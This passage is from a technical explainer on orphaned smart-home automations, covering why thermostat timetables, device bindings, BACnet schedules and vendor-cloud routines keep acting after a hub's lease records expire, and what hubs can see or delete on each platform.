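| 9:01 to 7:59 the next day | Neither timetable has anything to do | 16°C |
| 8:00 the next day | The hub sends 20°C again | 20°C |

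The room's target is 20°C for one hour a day. The central record lists a valid rule with a tag and a current lease, and the hub's log shows that the rule ran on time. An owner who checks them will probably suspect a faulty thermostat or ask the agent to fix the rule. The agent might then add a second rule that sends 20°C at 9:05. This works until the thermostat's next transition, and the household ends up with three rules when it needs only one.

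The thermostat's schedule changes the setpoint only at a transition, so it doesn't continuously override outside commands. If the thermostat has a hold function, it should also ignore transitions while the hold is on. Some thermostats report whether a person, a schedule or an outside command last changed the setpoint, which would explain the drop at 9 a.m.

Commands to battery-powered valves may arrive in a different order from the one in which the hub sends them. Z-Wave valves sleep to save power and collect waiting commands when they wake. One user in the openHAB thread recommends a wake-up interval of about 300 seconds. At that interval, a hub might send 20°C at 8:58, the valve might switch itself to 16°C at 9:00, and the hub's older command might arrive at 9:02 and set it back to 20°C. On another day the valve might wake at 8:59, and the setting would stay at 16°C after the 9:00 switch.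 The same two timetables can therefore produce different results on different days.

These sequences follow from how the devices store and receive setpoints. The forum posts don't help to estimate how many homes have two competing timetables.

### Timers and scripts in relays and valves

A relay is a remotely controlled switch, often installed behind a light switch or inside a plug. The simplest rule it can store is a countdown that turns it off a few minutes after it turns on. Relays that run Tasmota, an open-source replacement for manufacturers' software, can store 16 timers as well as rules that respond to events. Newer relays from Shelly can store timed jobs and run small JavaScript programs.

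Such a program is more flexible than a timetable because it can wait for an event, check a condition and send commands to other devices over the home network. A relay in the hall could control a heater in the bedroom, for example. If the owner sets the program to start automatically, it resumes after a power cut. A hub may present the same relay as a single on/off switch, and the hub's log would show only that the relay and the heater changed state.

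Manufacturers also use their own timetable formats. Milesight's *Commands for Schedule Settings* describes a heating device with 16 numbered events. Each has a time, a set of weekdays, a target temperature from 5 to 35°C and its own on/off setting. The device can control temperature, valve opening or both. An investigator would have to check all 16 events, including the disabled ones, because a single command can re-enable one.

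Welrok's *Schedule*, a guide to controlling the company's devices over a local network, describes a short command that returns a device's whole timetable. The sample response has four entries for each day, apparently 30°C from 6 a.m., 25°C from 8 a.m., 30°C from 5 p.m. and 25°C from 10 p.m. By default, the device refuses changes over the local network unless the sender has a security token, so a hub without the token may be able to read the timetable but not correct it.

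### Building controllers and BACnet's 16 priority levels

In an office building, small controllers near the equipment usually run the heating and ventilation, and a central computer called the supervisor monitors and adjusts them. Many of these systems use BACnet, a building automation standard that represents each temperature setting, fan or valve as an object with a current value. Engineers call these objects points.

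A BACnet Schedule object contains a weekly timetable, exceptions for days such as public holidays, a list of points to control and a priority for its commands. It can be stored in the controller, where it keeps running when the supervisor is off.

BACnet avoids the last-write-wins problem by giving each commandable point 16 slots, numbered by priority. Level 1 is the highest and is meant for manual life-safety commands. Level 8 is for manual commands from an operator, and level 16 is the lowest. A command fills the slot for its level and leaves the others unchanged. The point then takes its value from the filled slot with the lowest number:

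value = the entry in the lowest-numbered filled slot, or the point's default value if all 16 slots are empty

To withdraw a command, the sender writes an empty value, called NULL, to its slot. This is known as relinquishing the command.

In the following example, the installer has set the controller's schedule to write at level 16 and the supervisor to write at level 10. Operators use level 8.

| Event | Level 8 | Level 10 | Level 16 | Setpoint |
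|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00: the schedule writes 20°C | empty | empty | 20°C | 20°C |
| 10:00: the supervisor writes 22°C | empty | 22°C | 20°C | 22°C |
| 12:00: an operator writes 19°C | 19°C | 22°C | 20°C | 19°C |
| 13:00: the operator relinquishes the command | empty | 22°C | 20°C | 22°C |
| 15:00: the supervisor goes offline | empty | 22°C | 20°C | 22°C |
| 18:00: the schedule writes 16°C | empty | 22°C | 16°C | 22°C |
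| 6:00 the next day: a technician clears level 10 | empty | empty | 16°C | 16°C |

When the supervisor goes offline at 3 p.m., its last command stays in the slot because the basic priority mechanism has no time limit for clearing it. The schedule runs correctly at 6 p.m., but the office stays at 22°C all night because the supervisor's command at level 10 outranks the schedule's at level 16.

An AI agent that works through the supervisor could cause the same problem. If its lease ends and the supervisor just stops sending commands, the agent's last temperature stays in effect. If the supervisor writes NULL, control passes to the next filled slot, which may belong to a schedule that has had no visible effect for months, so whoever ends the lease needs to know what that schedule will do.

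The installer could also have reversed the priorities, with the schedule at level 9 and the supervisor at level 10. The controller would then accept the supervisor's command and confirm the write, but the setpoint wouldn't change as long as the schedule had a value in its slot. A log of successful commands is therefore weak evidence that they had any effect.

BACnet comes closer to tags and leases than the home standards do. Newer editions define optional properties that record which device or object wrote a value and when, but not the person or request behind it. A Schedule object also has an effective period with start and end dates. It stops controlling its points outside that period, but an installer still has to make sure that its last value doesn't stay in the slot.

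Occupants usually see a much simpler version of such a system. UC Merced, a university in California, gives each room a standard schedule for the hours when people use it. Someone who works there late can turn on the heating or cooling for a set time. Pressing the reset button ends this override early and returns the room to its standard schedule, which the override doesn't change.

### Timetables that nobody wrote as a rule

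Some devices come with a schedule already stored. The Z-Wave thermostat with 32 schedule settings comes with changes set for 6 a.m., 9 a.m., 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. Matter's built-in schedules may also come from the manufacturer, and a controller can edit them but not delete them. A factory reset could therefore erase a schedule written by an agent and restore an older one that nobody in the household chose.

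Other actions result from how a controller applies its schedule. At UC Merced, heating or cooling starts an hour before the time in a room's schedule so that the room is comfortable when people arrive. Many home thermostats have a similar function, which may use how quickly the room warmed up in the past to estimate how early to start. If the guest-room thermostat has this function, the heating could start at 5:50 a.m. even though the stored transition is at 6:30 and there is no rule for 5:50.

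A learning thermostat creates its own schedule. Google's Nest Learning Thermostat, for example, builds one from the temperatures people choose at different times of day. A provenance tag could name the thermostat as the schedule's creator, but there is no single request or creation date to record, because the schedule comes from many small adjustments and keeps changing.

The thermostat could also learn from an agent's commands. Suppose the agent keeps the guest-room rule in the hub, with a proper entry and lease, and the hub sets the thermostat to 21°C every morning at 6:30 for two weeks. If the thermostat treats remote commands like turns of its dial, it may add a 6:30 warm-up to its own schedule. When the lease ends on 23 January, the hub stops sending the command, but the thermostat could continue to heat the empty room. This depends on which adjustments a particular thermostat model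 learns from. An owner could test it by sending the same remote command every day for two weeks, stopping, and checking the thermostat's schedule.

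## What can a hub see of routines kept in vendor clouds and other apps?

The front-door rule in the example house runs in the lock maker's cloud, and the hub has only an entry that describes it. What the hub can learn about the rule depends on how the hub connects to the lock and on what the lock maker lets other programs read.

### From the clock to the lock

On a weekday at 5:30 p.m., the following happens:

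1. A clock in the lock maker's cloud reaches the stored time, and the cloud looks up the action.
2. The cloud sends an unlock command over the internet to the lock, or to a small bridge that passes it on by radio.
3. The lock draws back its bolt and reports its new state to the cloud.
4. The cloud updates the lock maker's app and any other service that the owner has linked to the account.

If the owner has linked the hub to the lock maker's account, the hub receives a report at step 4 that the door is now unlocked. A lock with its own radio connection to the hub may report the change directly, but with no more detail. Without either connection, the hub receives no report.

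Sometimes the command itself passes through a hub. *Who's In Control?* (Jia, Yuan et al., 2021) describes manufacturers' hubs that connect to devices by Zigbee, Z-Wave or Bluetooth and relay messages to and from the manufacturer's cloud. Such a hub could log the command and its time, which is better evidence than a changed state, but the rule that triggered the command stays in the cloud.

A hub that polls a cloud at intervals can also miss short events. According to Home Assistant's *Alexa Devices*, its Alexa connector requests sensor data from Amazon every five minutes by default, although changes to lights arrive as they happen. If a hub polled the lock maker's cloud every five minutes, the hub's history could omit a door unlocking at 5:31 and locking itself at 5:34.

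A report that a device's state has changed could also give the reason. Alexa's format requires a reason, which the device maker's cloud supplies when it notifies Alexa. Amazon's *Best Practices to Accurately Send State and Change Reports* (2021) includes a rule trigger among the possible causes. Amazon's reference page, last modified on 28 September 2026, lists only four: use of the device maker's app, a periodic poll, physical use of the device, and use of Alexa by voice or app. A timed unlock fits none of these. If the lock maker chooses "app interaction" as the nearest match, the report will suggest that a person unlocked the door.

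### What Google Home shows to other programs

Instead of watching for effects, a hub can try read-back, which means requesting the rules themselves from the cloud.

Google's Home APIs let an app list, read, change and delete automations, according to Google's *Build an automation on Android*. The result for each automation contains a name, a description, an ID, an on/off flag and the full sequence of starters, conditions and actions. An app can also search for every automation that involves a particular device. The sample result has no field for a creator or a creation date.

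The list includes only automations that the same app created. In *Missing automations in Home APIs*, an answer on Google's support forum, GoogleDeveloper explains that Google checks this by comparing package names, which are identifiers such as com.example.appname. If a developer changes an app's package name, the app can no longer find its earlier automations, though they remain in the home. GoogleDeveloper names one exception, the Google Home app, which lists every automation in the home. The answer is undated and may no longer be fully accurate, because the Google Home app now hides private third-party routines, as Oberoi reported.

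An agent using Home MCP can see automations it didn't create but can't delete any, whereas an app using the Home APIs can delete only automations it created.

An automation that an app can't list may still interfere with those it can list. Google limits each developer's automations to 128 runs per home per day, and a rule that runs every ten minutes would need 144. If an earlier version of an app left such a rule behind, and Google counts both versions under the same developer, the newer rules could stop running for no visible reason.

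According to Google's *Automation API on Android overview*, Google's cloud copies some automations to a Google hub in the home, which can then run them without an internet connection. Every device in the automation must be a Matter device that the hub can reach locally. Google updates the copy when someone creates or changes the automation and when the hub reconnects after an outage. If an owner deletes an automation from a phone while the home's internet is down, the hub can't receive the change and may keep running its copy until it reconnects.

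### SmartThings keeps app routines out of its public interface

SmartThings' official developer page *Rules* explains that a rule runs on the hub if every device and service in it supports local execution, and otherwise in the SmartThings cloud. This updates the 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, which described SmartThings automations as cloud programs. Even when a rule runs on the hub, other programs in the house may be unable to read it.

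Programs can create, read, update and delete SmartThings rules through a public interface called the Rules API, according to the API catalogue API Evangelist. These operations don't cover routines that people create in the SmartThings app. In PWBarrett's *Rules API broken?*, a thread on the SmartThings forum, a request for the list of rules succeeded but returned nothing. A SmartThings employee explained that the account contained only app routines. PWBarrett had previously been able to run these routines through the API, but the engineers considered this a bug and had fixed it.

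Another user in the thread noticed a second change. SmartThings' command-line tool had long shown only the rules it had created itself, but now it also showed rules from the user's other programs. A hub that relies on read-back would have to allow for such changes, because an empty list can mean either that the home has no rules or that the program isn't allowed to read them.

Sources disagree about where owners can see rules that a program created. According to the official page, they appear in the app's Routines tab. A reply in another forum thread, *When I create rules through REST API, I can't see this automation*, says the mobile app doesn't show them but SmartThings' Advanced Web App shows every type. Neither page is dated, so the app may have changed between them. Checking the web app as well would give an owner a better chance of finding every rule.

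In *How to identify the automation rule installer?*, SmartThings user IoT_J describes finding unfamiliar rules in a home where two relatives were staying temporarily and had access to the devices. The data identified the home but not the person who had installed the rules. A staff member confirmed that no public command reveals the creator, but offered to have the team investigate if IoT_J sent the home and rule IDs. Samsung may therefore have this information, or be able to reconstruct it, even though the household can't read it.

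### Alexa gives a hub buttons and a voice log

Home Assistant's Alexa connector signs in with the owner's Amazon email address, password and a one-time code. It provides buttons that run Alexa routines, but its documentation describes no way to read what a routine does, see who created it or delete it. The hub can read the time and label of the next alarm, timer and reminder, so a 7 a.m. reminder would appear in the hub, but a routine scheduled for 7 a.m. might not.

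Amazon's tools for developers mostly help them add routines. Amazon's *Drive skill engagement with Routines* explains how a company that makes a skill, an app for Alexa, can write a routine that a customer enables by saying yes. Developers can also supply new triggers, but they need Amazon's permission, according to its *Steps to Create Custom Triggers for Routines*.

The connector does collect some evidence of who asked for a routine. For each voice interaction, Home Assistant can record the spoken command and Alexa's reply. If Alexa recognizes the voice, the record also includes the speaker's first name and whether they are an adult or a child. When someone dictates a routine to an Echo speaker, the hub could have the request, the time and the name, which is most of a provenance tag. It wouldn't have the routine itself or any changes made later in the Alexa app.

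The same connector might let an agent create a routine outside the hub. Home Assistant's *Send text command* explains that the hub can send Alexa a text version of any request a person could speak. Alexa+ creates routines from spoken requests, so an agent working through Home Assistant could probably create one this way. The hub's log might show the text, but the new routine would not appear in the hub's list of automations. An owner could test this by sending a text request for a harmless routine, such as one that announces the time.

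Some routines that look useless have a purpose. Amazon sometimes sends sensor updates only if it detects that Alexa is using the sensor. Home Assistant therefore recommends creating an Alexa routine that starts when the sensor detects someone but has no actions. Anyone tidying the Alexa account might delete this empty routine, and the hub's sensor readings could then go stale.

### The platforms compared

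The table shows what an outside program can do. "Undated" means that the documentation or forum answer has no date.

| Interface | List routines | Read their contents | Learn who created them | Delete them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home APIs | Only those from the same app | Yes, for those | No creator field in the sample result | Yes, for those | March 2025 and November 2026 |
| Google Home MCP | Yes, including those people made in the app | Yes | No documented label | No, but an agent can deactivate them | November 2026 |
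| SmartThings Rules API | Only those created through the API | Yes, for those | No | Yes, for those, according to API Evangelist | Undated |
| Alexa through Home Assistant | Buttons that run routines | No documented way | No documented way, though the voice log may help | No documented way | November 2026 |

Tuya and IFTTT are harder to classify. Tuya runs the cloud behind many brands of plugs and bulbs. Its developer platform has offered commands to list, edit and delete a home's automations, but a hub needs developer access linked to the owner's account to use them. IFTTT, short for If This Then That, stores rules that connect other companies' services. A rule might turn on one company's lamp when another company's sensor detects rain, and neither company would need a copy of the whole rule. The owner can find the rule in the IFTTT account, but it is unclear whether a hub can list it there.

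### Linked accounts and the permissions they leave behind

A cloud can run a routine on another company's device only if it has permission to control that device. Owners usually give this permission by linking two accounts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Authorisation inconsistency in IoT third-party integration*, describe the process, which uses a common standard called OAuth 2.0. For Alexa and the front-door lock, it would work like this:

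1. In the Alexa app, the owner selects the lock maker, signs in to the lock maker's account and approves the connection.
2. The lock maker's cloud gives Amazon's cloud an access token, a piece of data that proves the owner's approval.
3. When an Alexa routine needs the lock, Amazon's cloud sends the command with the token. The lock maker's cloud checks the token and passes the command on.

The token is meant to last, so the owner doesn't have to approve the connection again. In one version of the process, the linked services recommend that it never expire. In another, Amazon's cloud would hold a second, long-lived token and use it to obtain new access tokens.

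The home's hub is not involved in these steps. If the owner removes the lock from the hub, Amazon's token still works, and so does any routine that uses it. Similarly, when the owner removes Home Assistant's Alexa connector, Home Assistant deletes its own devices and entries, according to the instructions, which include no step for deleting a routine at Amazon.

Google states that if an owner revokes all the permissions of an app that uses the Home APIs, the app's existing automations stop working. Google also warns that disconnecting an app doesn't delete its automations. These statements can both be true if the automations stay in the list without running. Disconnecting an app in this way may therefore leave fewer working orphaned rules than the warning alone suggests. Google's overview doesn't explain whether the automations would start again if the owner later restored the permissions.

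Permissions can also pass from person to person. Suppose the owner shares the lock with the guest, who links it to a personal Google account and creates a routine there. When the owner ends the sharing, the guest's permission and the permission of the guest's Google account should both end:

owner → guest → guest's linked service

Chen and colleagues bought one device for each of 19 platforms and checked by hand whether this happened. They tested links with Alexa, Google Assistant and IFTTT, and checked whether a former owner's linked service lost access after a new owner reset the device. Eight of the 19 platforms failed at least one of these checks. The new owner or host couldn't see the remaining permission, and the home's hub wouldn't see a routine in the other person's account either. One device per platform is enough to show a fault in the platform's cloud, but the companies may have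 fixed these faults since 2021.

An earlier study, *Shattered Chain of Trust* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2020), reached a similar conclusion about links between clouds. The researchers built a partly automated tool to check how companies pass on permission to control devices. They confirmed serious flaws with working demonstrations and measured how common they were. Some flaws gave people such as former tenants access to a device, and others let an attacker impersonate a device and trigger actions by other devices. The researchers trace the problems to the lack of a common standard, which left each company to design its own method. The companies they contacted acknowledged the flaws.

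Impersonation can make a legitimate rule act at the wrong time. A central record might not reveal this, because the rule's tag and lease would be correct and the hub's log might show an ordinary trigger.

### One device, several ways to control it

Jia and colleagues, who studied the device itself, use "channel" to mean the app, cloud, device software and anything else that lets a person manage a device through one system. An August lock, for example, could have three channels: August's own app, Apple's HomeKit and a SmartThings hub that uses Z-Wave. Each could control the lock without notifying the others, much as unrelated administrators can share a device through Matter fabrics.

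The researchers bought 14 popular devices, including locks, lights, cameras and garage door controllers, and found confirmed or potential weaknesses in all of them. In one case, an owner who used only Apple's Home app left the manufacturer's channel unclaimed, and a guest with access to the Wi-Fi could claim it and keep control of the garage door. In a second case, a guest still had access through one channel after the owner had withdrawn it in another.

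The study examined access, not automations. But a person who controls a device through a manufacturer's app can often create schedules there too, and there is no reason a hub on another channel would receive them. A household may therefore need to check channels it has never used.

As a defense, the researchers built CGuard, which manufacturers could add to a device's software. It oversees all the channels in one place, so that none stays open without the owner's knowledge. In tests on a smart light the researchers had built from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, CGuard worked with HomeKit and Alexa and removed the weakness. It doesn't list the rules stored behind a channel, but it could still help when a lease ends, since closing the lock maker's channel should block the front-door routine even if the routine remains in the cloud. The owner would also lose the lock maker's app,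 and perhaps its updates.

The manufacturers of all 14 devices acknowledged the findings, and at the time of publication the researchers were helping several of them, including August and Philips, with repairs. It is unclear how many of those devices are now safe. *Seamlessly Insecure* (Shafqat and Ranganathan, 2024) found the same problem in newer products. Of the 15 Matter devices tested, five, from four brands, left the manufacturer's channel open to outsiders after the owner had set them up with a Matter hub. All five used the same app, AiDot. On four of the other devices, the manufacturer's channel had closed properly after setup, so a device can use the Matter standard without having this fault.

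Shafqat and Ranganathan recommend that a device allow only one active channel at a time. This would make a central record much more reliable, because a device under the hub's control couldn't also take commands from its manufacturer's cloud. It would also prevent households from using the hub and the cloud together, as many probably want to. CGuard allows several channels but requires manufacturers to coordinate them.

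### What a mediator between devices and clouds can add

In *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and Du (2023) studied homes in which each platform sees only some of the devices and commands. They compared nine earlier systems for detecting conflicts between automations and found that none supported homes with several platforms. Their system, IoTMediator, runs on a computer in the home, between the devices and their platforms. Commands from apps, voice assistants and automations pass through it to the devices, and the devices' reports pass through it back to the platforms.

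A lock can have one ID in SmartThings and another in Alexa. IoTMediator assigns the lock a single ID and keeps a table that links that ID to the one each platform uses. It can then match commands from different clouds to the same lock.

The system describes each automation as a trigger, a condition and an action:

R = ⟨T, C, A⟩

The system checks pairs of rules for several patterns. In one, called chained execution, the first rule's action triggers the second rule. In another, the two rules have opposite actions and may conflict. The system then monitors the home to find which of these possible interactions occur, and offers the owner ways to handle them.

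Chained execution could easily confuse the owner of the example house. Suppose the hub has a permanent rule that turns on the hall heating when the front door unlocks. After the guest leaves, the lock maker's cloud still unlocks the door at 5:30 p.m., and the hub heats an empty hall. The hub's log correctly records the heating rule as the cause. A mediator could also show that an unlock command arrived from the lock maker's cloud just before the rule ran.

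Chi and colleagues tested the system in two real homes:

| Home | Residents | Devices | Automation apps | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 1 | 22 | 21 | SmartThings, Alexa, IFTTT and Philips Hue |
| Two-floor house | 2 | 22 | 14 | SmartThings, openHAB and Philips Hue |

They report that it detected every type of interaction they had defined and significantly outperformed earlier systems. A test in two homes can show that the design works, but not how often such interactions occur elsewhere.

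A mediator also can't replace read-back. IoTMediator needs the text of the automations to predict which ones might interact, and it relies on existing techniques to extract them. Without that text, it could detect an unlock command every weekday at 5:30 p.m. but couldn't determine who created the routine or whether it also has a summer timetable. It also wouldn't detect commands that devices send each other without going through it, such as a press on the guest's heater button.

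### Does the EU Data Act let users export their routines?

The EU's Data Act, in force since January 2024 and applicable since 12 September 2025, gives people access to data from the connected products they use. Under Article 4, if users can't get the data directly from the product or its service, the company that holds it must provide it on request, free of charge and in a common, machine-readable format. The company must provide it continuously where relevant and technically feasible. For products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, Article 3 also requires companies to design them so that users can get the data directly, where relevant and technically feasible.

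Whether a routine counts as such data depends on the definitions. The Act covers data from a "related service", such as the app and cloud that let a lock perform its functions. This includes data representing user actions or events related to the product, if the data were "recorded intentionally by the user" or arose as a by-product of the user's actions. The Act also applies to virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product.

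An owner could argue that saving a routine is a user action, that the owner recorded it intentionally, and that the company can easily retrieve it. The company could reply that the definition covers what people and devices have done, while a routine is an instruction for the future and so part of how the service works. A log entry showing that the door unlocked at 5:30 p.m. fits the definition much better than the rule that unlocked it.

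Routines written by AI are harder to classify under the Act. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude information that a company infers or derives from the data through additional investment. The European Commission's frequently asked questions on the Act similarly distinguish raw or pre-processed data from derived data. If an owner asks an assistant to save energy and the assistant chooses the temperatures, the request comes from the owner, but a company might argue that the temperatures are derived. Neither the Act's definitions nor this distinction settles whether they are.

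If the right does cover routines, Article 5 would let an owner have them sent to a hub provider, unless the EU has designated that provider as a gatekeeper. The right would provide a copy but no way to delete the original. An owner in the EU could test whether routines are covered by asking the lock maker for the stored routine as well as the lock's history, and taking a refusal to the national authority that enforces the Act.

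## Why does a rule keep running after its lease has lapsed?

When a lease ends in the central record, the hub can stop a rule that runs on the hub. A rule that runs on a thermostat, a button or a vendor cloud stops only if that device or cloud also has the end date or receives an instruction to stop.

### What a lease does in a distributed system

The idea comes from research on computer networks. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for workstations that keep temporary copies of files from a shared server. The copies save time, but a workstation might go on using an old version after someone has changed the file. With a lease, this can't happen:

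1. A workstation loads a program from the server and receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time, nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. Five seconds later, the workstation runs the program again from its own copy, without contacting the server.
3. After ten seconds, the workstation has to check with the server before it uses the copy again.
4. If someone installs a new version, the server asks every workstation with a lease for approval. If one of them doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease has expired and then makes the change.

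Step 4 works because both machines have the end time. A broken cable can delay the change by up to ten seconds, but the workstation still stops using the old version when its own clock reaches the end time. Gray and Cheriton describe this as drawing conclusions from the passage of time, "possibly in the absence of communication".

To be safe, the workstation has to stop slightly before the server assumes that it has. Its usable term is:

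t_c = max(0, t_s − (m + 2p) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m is the time a message takes to arrive, p is the time a machine needs to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. A server clock that runs too fast or a workstation clock that runs too slowly can break the guarantee, while the opposite errors only cause extra messages.

With the file use that Gray and Cheriton recorded, a ten-second lease produced only 4.5% more server traffic than one that never expires. Frequent renewals would be a greater burden for a battery-powered radiator valve.

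The paper also describes the Andrew file system, which had no real leases and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. A workstation that missed a notice could keep using old data, so workstations also checked with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

In the example house, only the hub stores the heating rule's end date. The thermostat has a clock, but its stored timetable contains no date to compare with it, so it can't end the rule by itself. If the hub sends a deletion when the lease ends but doesn't check that it worked, it has no grounds to conclude that the rule has stopped.

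### Rules that can act and rules in the record

Let R be the set of rules that are able to act at a given moment. Let I be the set of rules with a current entry in the central record, which means an entry with its tag and an unexpired lease. The two sets should be identical, but they can differ in two ways:

R ∖ I = rules that can act but have no current entry

I ∖ R = current entries for rules that no longer exist

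R ∖ I contains all unrecorded and orphaned rules. The guest-room timetable joins them if it keeps running after 23 January.

An entry whose rule no longer exists can be dangerous if the rule protected something. Suppose the record lists an association that closes the main water valve when a sensor detects a leak. Someone resets the sensor to fix a fault, which erases the association. The entry remains, and an agent still renews its lease every month, but the valve would stay open during a leak.

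A changed rule appears in both differences. If the owner moves the front-door routine from 5:30 to 6 p.m. in the lock maker's app, the 6 p.m. rule is in R ∖ I and the 5:30 rule is in I ∖ R. A check that only counted rules would find the same number on both sides and miss the change.

### Three kinds of expiry

How long a rule can overrun its lease depends on what happens at the end date.

| At the end date | Longest overrun |
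|---|---|
| The executor checks the date and stops the rule | One checking interval, plus any error in the executor's clock |
| The hub sends a deletion to the executor | Until the executor is reachable and carries out the deletion |
| The hub marks the entry as expired or removes it, and does nothing else | No limit |

An executor that checks its leases once a minute can run a rule for up to a minute too long. If it checks right before every action, the rule acts late only if the clock is slow, and a clock that is two days slow lets it run two extra days.

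The delay before a deletion takes effect depends largely on how the device gets its power. A mains-powered device can usually receive the delete command at once. Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Sleeping Nodes* describes two designs for battery-powered Z-Wave devices. Some, such as door locks, listen for a special radio signal so often that a hub can wake them within about a second. Others receive nothing until they wake on their own and notify the hub, which can queue commands for them in the meantime.

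A temperature sensor in Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Battery Support Basics* (2022) wakes and notifies its hub every 70 minutes. If a deletion failed at two wake-ups and succeeded at the next, the rule could run for up to three and a half hours after its lease lapsed. According to *FAQ*, a SmartThings forum post on battery-powered devices, most manufacturers let such devices apply new settings only every four hours, or even once a day. These figures are only a rough guide, because associations and timetables may not follow the same pattern as ordinary settings.

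The queue itself can disappear. In *Battery powered zwave t-stats.. how do they work with HA?*, a Home Assistant user writes that queued commands are lost if the Z-Wave driver restarts. A reply in *Battery level, Aeotec Door/Window sensor 6 ZW112* reports the same for openHAB. If a hub queues the deletion of an entry at noon and restarts for an update that night, it could lose both the deletion and any record that it was pending. These are users' descriptions, and either program may have changed since.

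A hub can notice that a device has gone silent, but this doesn't help much. According to Silicon Labs, a hub can treat a device that wakes on a timer as failed once its silence exceeds twice its interval plus 10%, or 154 minutes for a 70-minute interval. There is no such limit for a device that wakes only when someone uses it. Home Assistant's *Zigbee Home Automation* gives six hours as the default before a silent battery-powered device counts as unavailable. A bedside button that nobody has pressed since morning could therefore appear unavailable and still be able to switch on a heater.

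A reachable executor may also reject the deletion or be unable to carry it out. A Zigbee thermostat, for example, may lack the optional command to clear its schedule.

When only the label expires, the rule keeps running until someone happens to find it, resets the device or lets its battery run out. If the hub also removes the entry, the rule is harder to find.

Network engineers distinguish soft state, which disappears unless something renews it, from hard state, which stays until something removes it. In *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols*, Ji, Ge and colleagues (2007) modeled a range of designs between the two. They found that adding explicit removal messages to soft state made systems much more consistent with little extra traffic. When a lease exists only in the hub, the entry describing the rule is soft state but the rule itself is hard state, so the entry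 expires while the rule keeps running.

### The example house after noon on 23 January

Suppose the leases reach day 14 on Friday, 23 January. The hub sends one deletion to each device it can reach, doesn't try again, and removes all four entries. The battery-powered bedside button is asleep, so it misses the deletion, and the hub can't delete routines from the lock maker's cloud.

| Time | What happens | Rules with a current entry | Rules able to act |
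|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11:59 a.m. | All four leases are current | 4 | 4 |
| Friday, noon | The hub stops the hall-light rule, and the thermostat clears its timetable. The request to the button fails. | 0 | 2 |
| Friday, 5:30 p.m. | The lock maker's cloud unlocks the front door | 0 | 2 |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | The guest room stays at 21°C | 0 | 2 |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | Someone changing the sheets bumps the button, and the heater turns on | 0 | 2 |
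| Monday, 5:30 p.m. | The front door unlocks again | 0 | 2 |

The hub successfully deleted the heating timetable at noon. The timetable had raised the setpoint to 21°C that morning and would have lowered it to 17°C at 10 p.m., so the setpoint now stays at 21°C until someone adjusts the thermostat. To end this rule properly, the hub would also have to restore the temperature that should apply without it.

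The heater button missed the unbind request because it was asleep. According to Zigbee2MQTT, this is the usual reason unbinding a battery-powered device fails. The bump on Saturday morning woke the button, but by then the hub had neither a pending request nor an entry.

If the plug had also been offline, the heater would have stayed off on Saturday, but the binding would still be stored on the button and could work again once someone reconnected the plug.

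### What 90 more days could cost

A forgotten button binding uses almost no energy until someone presses the button. What matters is how long the heater then stays on:

energy = power × share of the time it is heating × hours switched on

If a 1.5-kilowatt heater's own thermostat keeps it heating 40% of the time, the heater uses 14.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, or 1,296 kWh in 90 days. At an assumed price of €0.30 per kWh, that costs about €389.

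If the room loses 50 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings and would otherwise stay at 17°C, holding it at 21°C under the radiator timetable takes an extra 200 watts.

| What remains after the lease | Extra heat over 90 days |
|---|---|
| The button binding, if nobody presses the button | 0 kWh |
| The button binding, if accidental presses leave the heater on half the time | 648 kWh |
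| The button binding, if one press turns the heater on and nobody turns it off | 1,296 kWh |
| The timetable, which heats the room to 21°C for 15.5 hours a day | 279 kWh |
| No timetable, but a setpoint that stays at 21°C | 432 kWh |

These figures are illustrations, and the radiator figures ignore the time the room takes to warm up and cool down. The heater and radiator figures shouldn't be added together, because both devices warm the same room. The actual amounts would fall as spring arrives.

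Deleting the timetable at the wrong time uses about 55% more heat than leaving it orphaned would have. The front-door routine costs almost nothing to run, but it would unlock the door 64 times in the same 90 days.

### Other ways to lose an entry

An entry can be lost long before its lease ends if the owner replaces the hub, because the devices may move to the new one without their history. Home Assistant's *Z-Wave* notes that the adapter, the radio that connects the hub to Z-Wave devices, permanently stores the network but not the additional metadata. A new hub can therefore query the devices and rebuild its list of them, but it can't recover a provenance tag stored only on the old hub.

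Resetting the adapter goes further, because it erases its list of paired devices and removes those devices from Home Assistant. The devices still belong to the old network until someone removes them from it, so associations between them should keep working.

Restoring a backup can make the record omit rules that are still running or list rules that no longer exist. If the household restores an 8 January hub backup midway through the guest's stay, all four entries disappear. So does the hall-light rule, which the hub stored, but the other three rules keep running. If the household instead restores a mid-January backup in March, the hub regains entries for rules that may no longer exist. A backup of the Z-Wave adapter wouldn't help in either case, because it holds network information such as the list of paired devices.

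Uninstalling an integration, the software that connects a hub to one kind of device, removes the hub's records of all the integration's devices and entities, according to a reply in *Noob can't delete dead Z-wave devices?*, a Home Assistant forum thread. This may not change the devices themselves. A reply in *How to do a proper Zigbee full reset?* explains that openHAB tries to remove a deleted device from the Zigbee network, but if this fails, the user can only force openHAB to drop its own entry.

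Zigbee2MQTT has the same option. According to an answer in *How can I unpair devices*, a forced removal only deletes the device from the database, and the device keeps the network's encryption key until someone resets it. In *CC1352P*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, Randy describes a Zigbee device that was off when it was removed. Once powered on, it rejoined and kept sending messages, although it was no longer in the server's list. If such a device has a binding, it may also keep carrying out that rule.

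Resetting a device may not remove its bindings either. A user in *How to completely remove a ZigBee device* reset a device, paired it again and found its binding still configured. But another user suspected that Zigbee2MQTT's files held leftover information, so the hub may only have displayed an old copy of the binding.

Replacing a broken device can change what a rule does without anyone editing it. Control4's *Removing Z-Wave devices* describes an option that gives a replacement the failed device's ID, and recommends this option when there are direct associations. The replacement can be a different type. If a fan takes over a lamp's ID, a button associated with the lamp may start to control the fan, while the central record still lists a lamp.

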